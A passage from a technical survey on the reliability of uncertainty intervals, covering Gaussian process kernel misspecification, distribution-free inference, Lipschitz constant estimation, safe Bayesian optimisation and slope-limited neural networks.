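At x = 0.75 the uncorrected intervals covered the true value 92 to 98 per cent of the time, so a user who checked only there would not have noticed a problem. Hadji and Szábo prefer multiplying a, because the other correction makes the intervals about seven times as wide. But at the peak, the intervals from their preferred method still missed the true value half the time. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it concerns the average distance between whole curves and allows a constant widening factor that the simulation left out. In their plots, a Matérn kernel also followed the curve better than the squared exponential, but they left it out of the table because it took too long to compute.

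### Why more data may not help

A kernel can have the wrong smoothness even with the best length scale. In *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, Rivera (2026) splits the prediction's expected squared error into the error that would remain with the best weights on the observations and an excess that measures how far the wrong kernel's weights are from the best ones. The usual variance formula leaves out the excess.

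Existing corrections account for uncertainty in the kernel's parameters, which causes an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. By Rivera's theorem, the excess error from assuming the wrong smoothness converges to a positive constant, however densely the observations fill the region, so those corrections cannot remove it.

If the kernel's parameters are fixed and the data are noisy, the error probably shrinks as data are added, rather than staying constant. In Hadji and Szábo's model, the posterior mean recovers a share n/(a·e^(i/a) + n) of the i-th coefficient, and this share tends to 1 as n grows. But at a given n it recovers only about the first a·log(n/a) coefficients, which for a = 1.25 is 8 coefficients at n = 1,000 and 17 at n = 1,000,000. A thousand times more data thus halves the error from the missing coefficients, while the reported standard deviation falls about twentyfold.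 The intervals get worse with more data whether the error stays constant or shrinks this slowly.

Rivera simulated functions on a square with four kernels, always fitted the squared exponential, and repeated each case 1,000 times. With 100 observations on a regular grid, nominal 95 per cent intervals at three test inputs had the following coverage.

| True kernel | Usual intervals | Rivera's corrected intervals |
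|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 94–95% | 99% |
| Matérn-5/2 | 88–91% | 96–97% |
| Matérn-3/2 | 82–86% | 94–95% |
| Matérn-1/2 | 63–69% | 86–88% |

In the Matérn-1/2 case, coverage at the centre of the square was 62 per cent with 36 observations and 63 per cent with 100. The true expected squared error there was 4.3 times the model's estimate. The fitted model treated some of the function's roughness as noise, a problem Jiménez and colleagues also found with neural networks.

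Rivera's correction rescales the model's variances according to its prediction errors. It repeatedly hides a fifth of the observations, predicts them from the rest, and divides the squared errors (after subtracting an estimate of the noise) by the model's predicted variances. If the ratio near some input is 3, the method triples the variance there. The intervals also allow for errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution. When the squared exponential kernel was correct, the corrected intervals were 53 to 70 per cent longer than necessary. Rivera considers the extra length acceptable because kernels are rarely exactly right. When the true function was very rough, even the corrected intervals contained it well under 95 per cent of the time.

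### Testing a kernel on held-out data

A Gaussian process can predict accurately and still give intervals that are too narrow. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) compared kernels on identical data. Squared exponential kernels predicted more accurately than Matérn-5/2, but their nominal 95 per cent intervals contained only about 34 per cent of the test points, compared with 74.5 per cent for Matérn-5/2. The unknown function was quadratic, which is very smooth, so a rough function cannot explain the overconfidence.

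Graziani and Ngom ran into the same problem with an algorithm for finding manufacturing settings that give a product the desired features. In tests where they knew the right settings, the algorithm approached them and then circled for many iterations. Its new measurements were very improbable under its own Gaussian process.

Their test uses the Mahalanobis distance. Let r be the list of errors on p held-out points, and let S be the covariance matrix that the model predicted for them. Then compute

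χ² = rᵀS⁻¹r.

If the model is right, this number follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, so it averages p with a standard deviation of √(2p). S matters because errors at nearby points should be similar. Suppose the model predicts two points with a standard deviation of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. If both errors are +1, χ² is 1.05, which is unremarkable. If one is +1 and the other −1, the squared errors are the same but χ² is 20, which a correct model would exceed about once in 22,000 tries.

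Graziani and Ngom built this test into the search algorithm. Whenever repeated tests gave implausible results, the algorithm added another randomly initialised component to its kernel and refitted it. With this automatic repair, the algorithm reached the solution in 18 iterations, compared with 136 in one run with a simple fixed kernel.

In a later controlled comparison, they drew a function from a Gaussian process with a Matérn-3/2 kernel, fitted three models to noisy samples of it, and tested each on 80 held-out points. The squared exponential model scored 129, a value a correct model would reach only about four times in 10,000. The Matérn-5/2 model scored 85.8 and the model with the true kernel scored 80.7, both plausible for a correct model.

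χ² can be about 80 even when the model predicts the individual errors badly, for example if half of the 80 squared errors are nearly twice what it predicts and the other half are nearly zero. A second check converts the correlated errors into 80 independent ones and computes, for each, the probability that a correct model would give a larger value. These probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the squared exponential model, too many were near 0 or 1, so large errors occurred more often than it predicted.

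Neither check distinguished Matérn-5/2 from the true Matérn-3/2 kernel, even though the two assume different numbers of derivatives. Graziani and Ngom don't see this as a failure, because in practice every kernel is somewhat wrong and the aim is to reject those that are inadequate for the task. They also warn that passing a check supports a kernel only for the kind of data tested. Held-out points that are far apart provide little information about how the function behaves over short distances.

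One can also drop the requirement that the kernel be right. Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, prefer that a false assumption lead to wider prediction sets rather than poor coverage, so they use conformal prediction. This method checks how well each candidate outcome fits the model compared with the observed examples, and discards candidates that fit unusually badly. If the new example comes from the same source as the old ones, the set contains the outcome with the promised frequency for any kernel. However, that frequency is an average over inputs, so the sets could still almost always miss the outcome near one peak. The guarantee also applies to the noisy outcome, not the conditional mean.

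### Whether the spread of predictions includes bias

Gaussian processes and deep ensembles are both called second-order methods in machine learning because they return a distribution over possible predictions. Researchers usually interpret the spread of this distribution as the part of the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. In their position paper, Jiménez and colleagues argue that such interpretations are "fundamentally incomplete", because a method without access to the truth cannot include its own bias in the estimate.

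Their paper adds that a deep ensemble's spread can also miss part of the variance. To measure how much trained networks vary, they generated 20 new datasets from their artificial curve and trained 10 networks with different random starting points on each. A deep ensemble trains all its networks on one dataset, so its spread captured the variation from the starting points but not the variation from drawing a different dataset.

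The posterior spread of a Gaussian process does include bias, in the amount typical of functions drawn from the prior. In the example with one noisy observation, squared bias made up two thirds of the posterior variance, 0.252 out of 0.377. If the true function is much rougher than the prior assumes, its bias is larger than the spread allows for, as happened at the peak in Hadji and Szábo's simulation.

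Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, replies to the position paper with a requirement that can be checked against data. In yes-or-no prediction, a second-order method gives each input a distribution over the probability of a yes. Hoarau calls the method epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same distribution, the share of yeses equals that distribution's mean. Equivalently, the variance of the individual predictions must equal their average squared distance from the share of yeses, p, because that average is the variance plus (p − their mean)².

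Hoarau uses this definition to prove an impossibility theorem, which states that if a method is epistemically calibrated, the spread adds no information about whether the outcome will be a yes once the mean prediction is known. The spread in such a model therefore cannot be used to detect bias. Hoarau regards this result as complementary to the position paper, and concludes that although nobody can estimate all of the reducible uncertainty, users can trust a second-order model locally if it passes the calibration test.

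Hoarau measures calibration by grouping inputs with similar predictions and comparing the actual squared error with the reported variance in each group. On a small artificial dataset, most Bayesian and ensemble methods did well. On a harder image task, random forests were the worst calibrated of the methods the measure suits, followed by Bayesian logistic regression, which had been almost perfect on the artificial data. Logistic regression assumes a straight boundary between the classes, and only the artificial data had one. The scores are roughly squared errors, so a group whose average prediction is 10 percentage points off adds only about 0.01, weighted by the group's share of the inputs.

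The position paper and the reply measure error against different things. Suppose every network in an ensemble predicts a 70 per cent chance of a yes for each of 1,000 inputs, and 700 outcomes are yeses. The ensemble has no spread and is epistemically calibrated. But if the true chance is 90 per cent for half of the inputs and 50 per cent for the other half, every prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points. Jiménez and colleagues would count this as bias, but Hoarau's measure would not detect it because it averages over the group. An analyst could find the bias by splitting the inputs by the feature that separates the two halves and comparing the rates, if the data include that feature.

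## What data cannot supply

Each interval for the conditional mean in the last two sections depends on something the analyst must provide, such as a curvature bound M, a norm bound B or a kernel. In general, the analyst can neither avoid these choices nor make them from the data alone. A few small calculations show why.

### Intervals with no assumption at all

When every outcome is a yes or a no, f*(x) is the probability of a yes at input x. Barber studied intervals that contain f*(x) at a new, randomly drawn input at least 90 per cent of the time, for every function f* and every distribution of the inputs. This requirement is mild because an interval can always miss at certain inputs, as long as those inputs are rare.

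Suppose f* is 0.5 everywhere and the inputs vary continuously, so that no two observations have the same input. A second function divides the input range into a billion equally likely pieces and gives each piece its own probability of a yes, picked at random between 0 and 1. Among 1,000 observations, the chance that any two fall in the same piece is about 1 in 2,000. If none do, every outcome comes from a different piece, and an analyst who doesn't know the pieces' probabilities has no reason to expect a yes more than a no. The outcomes then look like 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, just as they do when f* is 0.5 everywhere, and no analyst can tell which function produced them.

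The interval must also contain f* 90 per cent of the time for the second function. A new input almost certainly falls in a piece without any observations, where f* is a random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of the data. The probability that an interval contains such a number equals the interval's length, so the length must average about 0.9. Since the data look the same in both cases, the interval is just as long when f* is 0.5 everywhere. More data cannot shorten it, because the same argument applies to a larger sample if we cut the range into smaller pieces.

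Barber's formula also gives the minimum for other probabilities. If the probability of a yes is t everywhere, the expected length of a 90 per cent interval is at least 1 − 0.1/(2t) for t between 0.1 and 0.5, and at least 5t for smaller t. The minimum is 0.83 for t = 0.3, 0.5 for t = 0.1 and 0.05 for t = 0.01, so the interval can be short only where the outcome is nearly certain. Barber also constructs a procedure whose length approaches this minimum as data accumulate, provided that some method can learn f*. For t = 0.5, the best it can do is report the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval the tenth time, which satisfies the definition but gives the user no information about the probability.

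A slope bound rules out the second function. If f* changes by at most 1 across the whole range, an honest 90 per cent interval from the binned model is about 0.18 wide with 2,000 evenly spread readings and about 0.09 wide with 16,000.

### Why predicting the outcome is easier

Conformal prediction gives intervals for the next outcome, as opposed to its conditional mean, without assuming smoothness. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, point out that an analyst can always check such intervals by holding back part of the data and counting how many of the held-back outcomes they contain. An analyst can't check intervals for the conditional mean this way, because the conditional mean is never observed.

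Medarametla and Candès (2021), in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, consider the median outcome at a new input instead of the mean. They prove that if an interval contains the median 90 per cent of the time for every distribution, it must also contain the outcome itself at least 90 per cent of the time whenever the inputs vary continuously. Conversely, any 95 per cent prediction interval contains the median at least 90 per cent of the time.

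Individual prices of the flats are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 30,000 euros, so an interval must be at least 99,000 euros wide to contain 90 per cent of prices and about 118,000 euros wide to contain 95 per cent. The narrowest assumption-free interval for the median price lies between those widths, however many sales the firm has on file. With the curvature bound of 24, 100 sales between 80 and 120 m² are enough for an honest 95 per cent interval about 13,000 euros wide.

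The average is even harder to estimate if outcomes have no upper limit. Medarametla and Candès cite a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage that, without any restriction on the distribution, not even the overall mean has an informative confidence interval. If one flat in a million sold for 100 billion euros, the average price would rise by 100,000 euros, but 99.9 per cent of samples of 1,000 sales would not include such a flat. Yes-or-no outcomes are easier because they cannot take such extreme values.

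### Inputs that repeat

The argument with the billion pieces fails when several observations share an input. Two outcomes at the same input agree half the time if f* is 0.5 everywhere, but two thirds of the time if f* is a random number between 0 and 1 at each input. With enough such pairs, an analyst can tell the two functions apart.

Lee and Barber worked out how often inputs must repeat for assumption-free intervals to shrink when outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Their effective support size, written S here, is the number of distinct inputs that together account for most cases. Among n observations spread evenly over S inputs, there are about n²/(2S) pairs with the same input. With 1,000 observations, that is five pairs for S = 100,000 and almost certainly none for S = 10 million. If S is far above n², the intervals cannot shrink. If S is far below n², their minimum length is proportional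 to S^(1/4)/n^(1/2), so multiplying S by sixteen doubles the length and quadrupling the data halves it.

Intervals can therefore be informative even if most inputs never occur in the data. Lee and Barber's procedure starts from any guess at the function, such as a trained neural network. It compares the guess with the average outcome at each input that occurs at least twice, subtracts the part of the discrepancy due to noise, and uses the remainder to set a margin that is the same at every input. The coverage guarantee holds even if the guess is very poor, but the margin is then wide. As with Barber's guarantee, coverage is averaged over inputs and is not guaranteed at any particular one.

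If the firm records floor areas in whole square metres, there are only 101 possible values between 50 and 150, and it can estimate the average for each one separately without a slope bound. With ten features that each take ten values, there are ten billion combinations, and n would have to be well above 100,000. The effective number of combinations may be much smaller, because most hardly ever occur. Knowing the distribution of the inputs in advance doesn't lower the minimum length, because the difficulty comes entirely from not knowing how outcomes depend on inputs.

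### When the degree of smoothness is unknown

Many analysts would accept that f* is smooth but could not say how smooth. An interval at a fixed input cannot keep its coverage for every function with slope at most L and also be shorter when f* is much smoother than that. Statisticians call this property adaptation, and Mark Low proved in 1997 that it is impossible here, as Barber recounts.

Suppose the binned model has 2,000 readings, noise of standard deviation 1 and a slope bound of 1. Suppose also that f* is zero everywhere, and we want a 95 per cent interval for its value at x = 0.5. A function that is zero except for a triangular bump at 0.5, with height 0.1 and sides of slope 1, also satisfies the bound. If the bump is there, the interval must contain 0.1 in at least 95 per cent of samples. But any test that wrongly rejects the bump at most 5 per cent of the time can detect its absence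 at most 31 per cent of the time. So when f* is zero, the interval still contains 0.1 in at least 69 per cent of samples.

The same calculation works for bumps of every height, upward and downward. Adding up the probabilities shows that the interval must average at least 0.24 in length, even though f* is constant. The binned model's honest, non-adaptive interval is 0.34 long. An analyst who knew that f* was constant could average all 2,000 readings and report an interval only 0.09 long. With 16,000 readings, the minimum falls to 0.12 and the length for a known constant to 0.03, so the relative disadvantage of not knowing that f* is constant grows with the data.

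The estimate can still be more accurate when f* is smooth. For example, choosing the bin width on held-out data tends to give wide bins when f* is flat, which reduces the noise. But the analyst cannot shorten the reported interval to match without losing coverage for the functions with a bump.

### Extra conditions that make adaptation possible

Some adaptation becomes possible if the interval only has to be right at most inputs instead of at a given one. Barber cites a 2014 result by Cai, Low and Ma that such intervals can adapt up to twice the assumed smoothness. An interval valid for all functions with a slope bound could then shrink at the faster rate n^(−2/5) when f* also has a curvature bound. The bumps that noise can hide become narrower as data accumulate, so missing one affects a smaller share of inputs.

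Going further requires ruling out some functions. One way is to assume that f* either has the higher degree of smoothness or differs from every function that does by at least a certain amount. This excludes functions such as the zero function with a small bump added, which are so close to a smoother function that data cannot reveal the difference.

Self-similarity, mentioned earlier with Hadji and Szábo's work on Gaussian processes, serves the same purpose. Under this condition, the wave coefficients hidden by noise continue the pattern of the visible ones, so an analyst can estimate how fast the coefficients fall and set the interval's width accordingly. The data cannot confirm the condition because it concerns the hidden coefficients. Some methods fail even when it holds, as the squared exponential intervals did on self-similar functions.

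Another option is to construct intervals for a smoothed version of f* instead of f* itself, as Genovese and Wasserman proposed in 2008. For the firm, the smoothed value could be the average price of all flats between 95 and 105 m². The ordinary interval of 1.96 standard errors is valid for that average without any slope bound, and the firm needs L only when it wants the price at exactly 100 m².

### Estimating the steepest slope

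Observations give a lower limit on a function's steepest slope but no upper limit, so they can show that an assumed slope bound is too small but cannot confirm that it is large enough. Suppose f* is zero between 0 and 1 except for one triangular spike, 0.5 high and 0.001 wide, whose sides have slope 1,000. If we observe f* without noise at 100 random inputs, there is about a 90 per cent chance that all of them miss the spike, and the data are then identical to those from a function that is zero everywhere. It takes about 3,000 random inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting the spike at least once.

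Spikes are harder to find when there are more features. With ten features, a spike that is 0.1 wide in each of them fills one ten-billionth of the cube, so a million random inputs almost certainly miss it. If its height is 0.5, its slope is only 10. Such a spike hardly affects a predictor's average error, but it breaks a guarantee meant to hold at every input.

The simplest estimate of L is the steepest slope between any two observations,

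max |y_i − y_j| / d(x_i, x_j),

which goes back to work by Strongin in 1973. Without noise it never exceeds the true constant, as Calliess notes, and it is usually too low. For the firm's two known averages, at 90 and 110 m², it gives 2,000 euros per square metre. Using 2,000 as the slope bound leaves a single possible price at 100 m², 298,800 euros, and the true average is 300,000. The envelope always has zero width between the two observations that set the estimate, so the method is most confident exactly where the function rose fastest.

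Noise pushes the estimate upward. Two readings taken at inputs 0.001 apart, with errors of up to 0.5 either way, can differ by 1 even if f* is flat. The estimated slope is then 1,000, and it can grow without limit as the inputs get closer together. Calliess's method, called LACKI for "lazily adapted constant kinky inference", subtracts an allowance λ from each difference between readings before dividing by the distance between inputs. If λ is at least twice the largest possible error, the estimate cannot exceed the true constant.

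Calliess tried both versions on the curve |cos(2πx)| + x with noise between −0.5 and 0.5, using the Hölder condition with exponent 1/2. Without the allowance the estimated constant was 128, and with λ = 1 it was 2.4. The true constant over a few periods of the curve is about 2.6, so the corrected estimate was close but slightly low.

Calliess proves that as the observations fill the input space, the largest error of the resulting predictor falls to at most λ/2 plus the noise limit, which is 1 here. This doesn't guarantee that the envelope is valid at any given sample size, because the estimated constant may still be too small.

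The largest observed slope can fall short of the true Lipschitz constant, and a common remedy is to multiply it by a safety factor. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, avoid this method, citing a proof that it is unreliable even for functions that do have a slope bound. They treat the slopes between pairs of observations as draws from a distribution whose upper end is the true constant. They fit a smooth curve to that distribution and use the point where the curve has fallen almost to zero as their estimate.

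Their method assumes that the steepest part of the function lies within the region the data span. For 1.5·sin(q), this holds if the observed values of q lie on both sides of zero, where the slope is 1.5. It also holds in the spike example, but the full slope of 1,000 appears only when both inputs of a pair lie on the same sloping side of the spike, which happens for one random pair in two million. The 4,950 pairs from 100 observations therefore give no basis for extending a fitted curve to that slope.

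Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, uses a formal test to handle Gaussian noise. For each candidate slope, the test considers all functions no steeper than that slope and finds the one closest to the sample averages. It then adds up that function's distances from the averages, measured in standard errors. Keslin rejects the slope if the total exceeds a cutoff, and the estimate is the smallest slope not rejected. Suppose the averages of many readings at x = 0 and x = 1 are 0 and 1, each with a standard error of 0.1. A function with slope 0.6 must miss the two averages by 0.4 in total, or four standard errors. The 95 per cent cutoff is about 3.2, so the test rejects that slope. The estimate is 0.68, the slope at which the total equals the cutoff.

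Despite the paper's title, this is a lower confidence bound, so the true constant is at least this large with 95 per cent confidence. Keslin states that an upper bound is impossible unless one samples every input. Keslin also proves that the estimate approaches the true constant as the number of sampled inputs grows. This is consistent with the spike example, because the number of inputs needed depends on the unknown function and is larger for a narrower spike.

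### Where slope bounds come from in practice

An upper bound on the slope therefore has to come from outside the sample. Physics sometimes provides one. Heating a litre of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so a 2-kilowatt element cannot heat 50 litres by more than 0.57 °C per minute, regardless of what a thermometer has recorded. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, also suggest detailed simulations, which help only if the simulator reproduces the steep parts of the real system. Where neither is available, analysts tend to estimate the slope and multiply it by a safety factor, as Sabug and Kerrigan did with a factor of 2.5.

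The choice affects safety when an algorithm experiments on a real machine. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best settings of a system that is slow or expensive to test, usually with a Gaussian process that predicts the results of untried settings. In the safe version, every setting tried must score at least h, because a lower score could mean a crashed robot or a harmed patient. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a setting known to be safe. It computes a lower bound on the score at each setting it has cleared, then uses a slope bound to decide how far from those settings it can go without the score dropping below h. Among the cleared settings that might be the best or might extend the safe region, it tries the one whose score is most uncertain.

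The lower bound is the Gaussian process's prediction minus β standard deviations, and a valid β requires an upper bound B on the function's norm under the kernel. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of replaced the valid β with a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4. To test this, they generated 100 functions with norm 10 and 10,000 noisy datasets for each. The range of ±2 standard deviations failed to contain the whole function for 27 per cent of datasets on average, and the rate varied widely between functions.

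They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 such functions, with 20 trials per run. If B is right, the valid formula for β should keep the chance of an unsafe trial below 1 per cent for each function. The last column of the table gives the average share of the possible improvement over the limit h that SafeOpt achieved.

| Method | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never got started | Improvement achieved |
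|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 4.0% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.9% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 77% |
| Slope bound only | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 91% |

With B = 2.5, the failure rate averages below 1 per cent but was 13 per cent for one function, so a user who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the guarantee had held. Overstating B prevents unsafe trials, but it makes the ranges so wide that most runs cannot take a first step. Even with the correct B, nearly a third of runs could not.

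Choosing a norm bound is also harder than choosing a slope bound. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. Numerical methods give only lower bounds on the norm, just as slope estimates give only lower bounds on the slope. An engineer can at least interpret a slope as how much the result can change when a setting changes by one unit.

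### Safety from a slope bound alone

Their alternative, LoSBO (for "Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation"), uses the cones of Lipschitz interpolation to decide what is safe. After a reading y at x₀ with noise of at most e, it clears every setting x for which

y − e − L·d(x, x₀) ≥ h.

If h = 0, y = 1, e = 0.1 and L = 3, the method clears all settings within 0.3 of x₀. The Gaussian process only determines which cleared setting to try next, so a poor kernel or a wrong β can waste trials but cannot make a trial unsafe. The guarantee is also stronger than SafeOpt's because it holds with certainty if L and e are correct.

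Overstating the slope bound does less harm here than overstating the norm did. With L = 6, the cleared region shrinks to 0.15 on either side, and the search takes smaller steps. Understating the slope bound still breaks the safety guarantee. If the true slope reaches 4, the score at distance 0.3 could be as low as 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, which is below the limit. Fiedler and colleagues didn't test this case, because they calculated L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10 per cent. Their table shows that a correct slope bound works better than a correct norm bound, but not how users would fare with their own slope bounds. LoSBO also gives up SafeOpt's theoretical guarantee that the search will explore far enough. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it would get stuck on some functions, though they encountered none.

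### Estimating the norm instead

Abdullah Tokmak, Dominik Baumann and their colleagues object that engineers rarely know the slope or the noise limit either, and that estimating a slope is about as hard as estimating a norm. They propose deliberately overestimating the norm from data. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) observed that the norm of the Gaussian process's prediction approaches the true norm from below as observations accumulate, so using it directly would be too optimistic. They therefore generated random functions that agree with the observations and have known norms. For their guarantee, they assume that the average norm of these functions is at least as large as the true norm.

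A later version, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), replaces this with the assumption that the true function's norm is drawn at random from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. At each step the algorithm generates 1,000 functions, discards the largest norms, nearly 80 of them, and uses the next largest as B. A neural network trained on similar functions can raise B but not lower it. If the assumption holds, there is 99 per cent confidence that B exceeds the true norm with probability at least 90 per cent. As the search collects data, the random functions become more alike and B gets tighter.

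The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the settings it has tried. A system often behaves smoothly at safe settings and erratically at unsafe ones, so a single norm for all settings can be needlessly large.

Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption amounts to a prior. The true function is fixed, and nobody can check that it resembles functions built from randomly placed copies of the kernel. In a test on 200 functions, B was too small only twice, well within the permitted 10 per cent, but the test functions were generated in much the same way as the random ones. The result is good evidence that the procedure meets the theorem's guarantee, but only weak evidence about a real system whose performance drops sharply and unexpectedly.

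On a function with norm 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when its norm bound B was 1 and failed to find the optimum when B was 25, while the new algorithm stayed safe and found it. The new algorithm also improved controllers in six simulated tasks without an unsafe trial, whereas SafeOpt with a small norm bound crashed a simulated lunar lander. On a real Furuta pendulum, which a rotating arm has to keep upright, the new algorithm improved the controller considerably in 30 trials, all safe.

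## Limiting the slope of a neural network

An engineer can limit the slope of a neural network when building it, but a bound on the slope of the unknown function f* has to come from outside the data.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple function called an activation. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. When two inputs pass through a ReLU layer, only the matrix can increase the distance between them, by at most a factor called its spectral norm. Adding the same constants to both doesn't change the distance, and ReLU never increases it.

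A network's slope is at most the product of its layers' stretch factors. For example, if a network has three layers with stretch factors 2, 1.5 and 1, two inputs that are 0.2 apart are at most 0.4 apart after the first layer and at most 0.6 apart after the second and third. The distance between any two inputs can at most triple, so the network's slope is at most 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3.

### Why the product can be far too large

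A network's slope reaches the product of its layers' stretch factors only if every layer stretches the same change by its maximum. Suppose one layer doubles its first number and halves its second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a stretch factor of 2, so the product is 4. But the two layers together return the input unchanged, so their combined slope is 1.

Activations further widen the gap between a network's steepest slope and the product of its layers' stretch factors. A small network can compute |x| by turning x into the pair (x, −x), applying ReLU and adding the two results. A change of 1 in x moves the pair by √2, and adding two numbers also has a stretch factor of √2, so the product is 2. The steepest slope is 1, because ReLU always sets at least one of the two numbers to zero. Ten copies in a row still compute |x|, but the product is 2^10 = 1,024.

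Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that calculating the exact slope is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, so no known method is fast enough for all large networks. Comparing sampled pairs of inputs gives only a lower limit on the slope, as it does for an unknown function. Anyone who wants a small upper bound therefore has to build it into the network or its training.

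### Penalties

The cheapest approach adds a penalty for steepness to the training loss. Khan and colleagues did this for networks that turn an image into a short list of numbers, which a classifier then uses. During training they add random noise to each image to make a neighbour. They then compare D, the distance between the two outputs, with d, the distance between the two images. For a slope limit L, the penalty is

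λ·max(0, D² − L²d²),

where the weight λ sets how much a violation costs.

With L = 0.032 and λ = 10, 25 per cent of the sampled pairs still violated the limit at the end of training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, 95 per cent did, and the average stretch was 0.081, about 2.5 times the limit. A larger λ reduces the violations but can cost a lot of accuracy, especially on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs:

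| λ | MNIST: pairs over the limit | MNIST: accuracy | CIFAR-10: pairs over the limit | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Imagenette: pairs over the limit | Imagenette: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 98.5% | 100% | 78.1% | 98% | 76.4% |
| 10 | 25% | 98.3% | 95% | 75.5% | 55% | 66.5% |
| 100 | 4% | 98.1% | 40% | 67.0% | 13% | 30.7% |

Even the lowest violation rates understate the problem, because the neighbours lie in random directions, which are rarely close to the steepest one. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if a network has slope 1 in one direction and is flat in all others, a random step of length d typically changes its output by only d/√784, or d/28. The measured stretch is then about 0.036 instead of 1. The average of 0.028 that Khan and colleagues measured on MNIST is therefore compatible with a much steeper slope in some direction.

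The penalty still helped in practice against adversarial attacks, which search for the small change to an input that does the most damage. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best penalised model classified about 53 per cent of MNIST digits correctly, while the models without a penalty fell to almost zero. The gains on the photographs were smaller and less consistent. Khan and colleagues call the robustness empirical because a stronger attack might break it.

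### Rescaling and rotating

Spectral normalisation directly limits each layer by dividing its weight matrix by the matrix's stretch factor. A layer that stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.5 then stretches them by 1 and 0.25. If every layer has a stretch factor of 1, the product of these factors is also 1, and multiplying the final output by L gives a network with slope at most L.

Software usually estimates the stretch factor by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction the matrix stretches most. After only a few steps the estimate is slightly too low, so the layer can slightly exceed its limit.

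The division also shrinks directions that were already within the limit. If a typical direction shrinks by half in each layer, ten layers reduce it to about a thousandth, and the network becomes far flatter than its limit requires. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) instead cap only the factors above the limit, so the layer in the example would have factors of 1 and 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way had a slope bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for a conventionally trained network with the same accuracy of about 45 per cent.

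A more thorough remedy is to use layers that preserve length, which means that their matrices only rotate and reflect. Every direction then has a stretch factor of exactly 1, and no signal fades. One can train such a layer by adjusting unrestricted numbers and converting them into a rotation. In two dimensions a single number is enough, since it can serve as the angle of rotation, and any value gives a valid layer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes many such conversions, as well as training methods that update a rotation matrix by applying small rotations to it. *Orthogonium* (2026) is a software library of these layers.

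ReLU sets every negative number to zero, which would undo part of the benefit. Slope-limited networks therefore often use activations that preserve the size of changes in their input, such as sorting small groups of numbers or taking absolute values.

Until recently, networks with a limited slope were small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained such networks with one and two billion weights. The larger one classified 57.0 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, where unconstrained networks exceed 80 per cent. In their experiments on 400 of the categories, accuracy kept rising as the networks grew wider, despite the limit on slope.

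### Stability and accuracy

Limiting a network's slope guarantees stability by bounding how much its output can change for a given change in its input. For example, if the slope is at most 3, changing the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.03.

Limiting a classifier's slope gives a radius within which no change to the input can alter the answer. Suppose a network with slope at most 1 gives an image a score of 3.0 for "cat" and 1.6 for "dog", its second choice. If the list of scores moves by a distance r, the gap between two of them shrinks by at most √2·r, when one falls and the other rises equally. The scores move no farther than the input does, so the answer cannot change until the input has moved by 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. In general, the radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2·L, where L is the limit on the slope.

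Hu and colleagues report that their largest model was both correct and provably stable on 41.2 per cent of inputs at a radius of 36/255, the same distance as changing one colour value in one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps. A version trained for a radius of 1 was correct on 41.0 per cent of inputs, and both correct and provably stable on 22.4 per cent.

The radius alone does not show whether a prediction is correct. A network that returns the same answer for every input is perfectly stable but useless. Brau and colleagues note that a model that is confidently wrong about an image stays confidently wrong throughout the radius.

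To say anything about accuracy, one also has to limit the slope of the truth. Let x_i be the training input nearest to x, at distance d. Write L_net for the slope limit of the network ĥ and L_true for that of f*. Moving from x to x_i changes the truth by at most L_true·d and the network's output by at most L_net·d. At x_i itself, the two differ by the network's error there. Adding these up gives

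|ĥ(x) − f*(x)| ≤ |ĥ(x_i) − f*(x_i)| + (L_net + L_true)·d.

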